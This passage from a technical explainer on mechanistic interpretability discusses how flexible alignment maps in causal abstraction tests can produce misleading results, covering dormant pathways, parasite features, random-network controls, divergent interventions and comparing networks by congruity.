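| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With rotations, the test identified the right algorithm both times, but with the non-linear map it could not. Because the right answer is known, this is the clearest evidence that flexible maps make the test uninformative. It is weaker evidence for rotations, because the researchers had trained each network to keep the variables in separate groups of neurons, so a test using rotations was bound to succeed.

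### How flexible should the map be?

Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions rules out the construction in the proof. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as lines and planes. If a network encodes the variable in question this way, a rotation can isolate it, so the restricted test can still find it.

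A rotation may not be able to isolate every variable. Suppose a network stores one variable as the length of an arrow in a plane and another as the arrow's angle. Polar coordinates separate the two, but no rotation does. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represented the days of the week as a circle and numbers as a helix. A rotation can still isolate the plane that contains a circle, so these examples are less of a problem, but other studies found variables that linear methods recover poorly.

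Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network really uses, and one who allows any map will find whatever they look for. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how complex the map may be. Researchers who trained probes had the same argument years earlier, because a complex probe can memorize the answers instead of reading them from the network. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but never agreed on a standard.

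Sutter and colleagues do not offer one either. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA with rotations followed the model's progress on the task much more closely than the IIA with non-linear maps did. Their intuition is that the variable is linear, but they admit that they cannot turn this into an argument. The IIA with rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even the rotations may have supplied part of the solution.

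Reporting the IIA for a range of maps, from simple to complex, seems better than reporting it for only one. For the largest Pythia model, the scores across such a range distinguish the trained network from the random one, but a single score from a complex map does not. Reporting a range still doesn't settle how complex a map can be before its success is no longer evidence that the network computes the proposed algorithm.

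### When several algorithms fit

Fixing the class of maps does not guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it.

A network can pass the test for two algorithms because both describe it correctly, one more coarsely than the other. For example, a network that computes whether each of two pairs matches will also pass as one that computes only whether the first pair matches. Passing for both is a problem when neither algorithm is a coarser version of the other, as with And-Or and And-Or-And. In that case, we cannot tell from a perfect score which intermediate results the network computes.

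### Dormant pathways

A misleading result is also possible with a single direction in a network's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. To swap a direction v (a vector of length 1) from input A into input B, we measure how far each input's activations extend along v, and move B's by the difference:

new activations = act_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

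Here p_A and p_B are the two measurements. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and consider a layer with only two activations. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for both, but a positive value would push the answer towards "Paris".

| Swapped from the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum | Activations afterwards | Effect on the answer |
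|---|---|---|
| first activation | (1, 0) | none |
| second activation | (−1, 0) | none |
| both activations | (1, 0) | none |
| the diagonal direction | (0, 1) | pushes it towards "Paris" |

The diagonal gives equal weight to both activations. The value along it differs between the inputs because of the first activation, and changing that value changes the output because of the second. The layer normally does nothing to distinguish the two landmarks, but a swap along the diagonal makes it look as if the city were stored there. A search for directions whose swaps have the desired effect, such as DAS, could easily find this direction.

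Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task with Mary and John. DAS identified a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, because these layers compress a long list of activations into a shorter one, and changes to the long list in many directions have no effect on the shorter one. In the same task they also found a direction that did represent the position of the names, and confirmed it by tracing how other parts of the model used it. So a successful swap may be genuine, but showing this takes additional evidence of this kind.

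According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction can be genuine even if later layers ignore part of it. That seems right. If the two activations in the example were (1, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, −1) for the Colosseum, the diagonal would naturally describe what the layer stores, although later layers would still read only the second activation. The original example is misleading because its second activation never varies in normal use. The reply therefore refutes the argument that any use of an ignored direction is suspect, but it does not refute the example.

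### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, published in November 2026, extends the problem to directions that are active in normal use. One direction in a network may separate two kinds of input while an unrelated direction controls some aspect of the output. An alignment map can join the two, so that swapping the first moves the activations along the second. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two kinds of input are far enough apart relative to the variation within each kind, and if the second direction controls the output reliably. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

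The first experiment used a rule that no competent English speaker follows. The verb was supposed to be "is" after "The man next to the counter" but "are" after "The woman next to the counter". The researchers looked for this rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions, so it was only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. With this map, swapping the subject's gender made the model favor singular or plural verbs as the rule required. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

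Finding that rule does no harm, because nobody would propose it. The second experiment is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed its variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The slightly more flexible map made the swaps work in Llama-3.1, where rotations had not worked reliably.

The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The two dimensions that the map found are therefore probably not where the model carries the 1. This is not quite conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the researchers were also able to make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the map had created the connection between the signal and the answer.

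The weak point is the word "unrelated", because the paper doesn't define exactly when two directions work independently. It relies on signs such as a right angle between them or our knowledge of the subject matter. Those signs are enough for gender and verb number, but with the carried digit, the researcher is trying to find out whether the two directions belong together, so the argument has to depend mostly on the removal test.

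For the 2025 theorem, this means a linear map rules out the lookup table but not every false match. The 2026 paper still recommends going beyond rotations to more flexible maps where simple ones fail, and then checking whether the result is a parasite.

### New names and random networks

The map in the proof is extremely overfitted, so an obvious response is to test it on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues did this in all their main experiments, and networks with random weights still passed. But in the task with Mary and John, the test sentences were new but used names that had appeared in training.

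When the names used for training and testing differed, the non-linear map failed on the random network. On the trained network it still had perfect IIA, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the random network had apparently learned to handle particular names, while the trained network represents the giver of the drink in a way that carries over to new names.

This is the most direct answer to the theorem, which doesn't cover inputs outside the training data. It also shows why a random network is a useful control, because if a map does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its success is weak evidence of what the network learned. Without the control, the perfect scores on familiar names would have looked like evidence that the network computes the proposed algorithm.

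Together, the two checks can show that a trained network contains something relevant that a random one lacks, but not which algorithm it uses. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the non-linear map matched both algorithms even though the network was trained and the test inputs were new. New inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters, as the new names did, and it is not always clear in advance which differences matter.

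### Keeping swaps close to normal activations

In the Eiffel Tower example, the swap produced activations of (0, 1), which the network never has on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common this is. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper proves that, if we try enough swaps, some will land outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. It also measures the effect for three common methods, including the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca. All three moved the activations further from normal than chance variation would.

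Unusual activations are harmless for many purposes if the difference does not affect later layers, but if they switch on a part of the network that is normally silent, the output may look right for the wrong reason. They can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, and nobody can test every context.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of the alignment map, to keep the activations after a swap close to the average of natural activations with the values the swap is supposed to produce. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, it reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while the IIA stayed above 99%, and the resulting maps worked better on classes that were not used to train them. According to the paper, the penalty lowers the risk of activating a silent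 pathway but does not remove it.

This alone does not solve the problem the theorem raises. In the adding network, we sent the mixed pair to a point right next to the activations for (4, 5, 3), an ordinary input for which S is 9 and z is 3. A lookup table can therefore keep every swap very close to normal activations with the right values. The penalty is more useful against dormant pathways, which by definition require activations that do not normally occur. It may miss parasite features, because the network may often use the direction that controls the output, but for other inputs.

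### Comparing networks with each other

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, without describing how either one works. This avoids the need to align a network with an algorithm.

Their method makes variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behavior on the task. It then checks whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. Two sets of activations resemble each other to the extent that a linear function can turn one into the other. If the two networks work alike, the variant should be the closer match half the time, and the score, called congruity, is 1. If the variant is always the closer match, congruity is 0.

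To test this, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They converted each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how similar the programs were.

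They then compared language models on the task with Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve it in one way and GPT-2 models in another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in the same family also share their design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they didn't solve the task the same way. The hand-written programs are better evidence because variants of the same program had different architectures.

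The theorem does not apply directly to this method, because there is no alignment map that could contain the algorithm's answers. A similar question about how flexible a map should be still arises, because the method counts only linear resemblance, so two networks that store the same variables in different non-linear ways could look unrelated. Sun and Toneva also need to know which components are irrelevant before they can make the variants. If two networks are equivalent, someone still has to work out what one of them computes, but they can choose the smaller one. On this task, for example, a researcher could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model instead of the 2.8-billion-parameter one.
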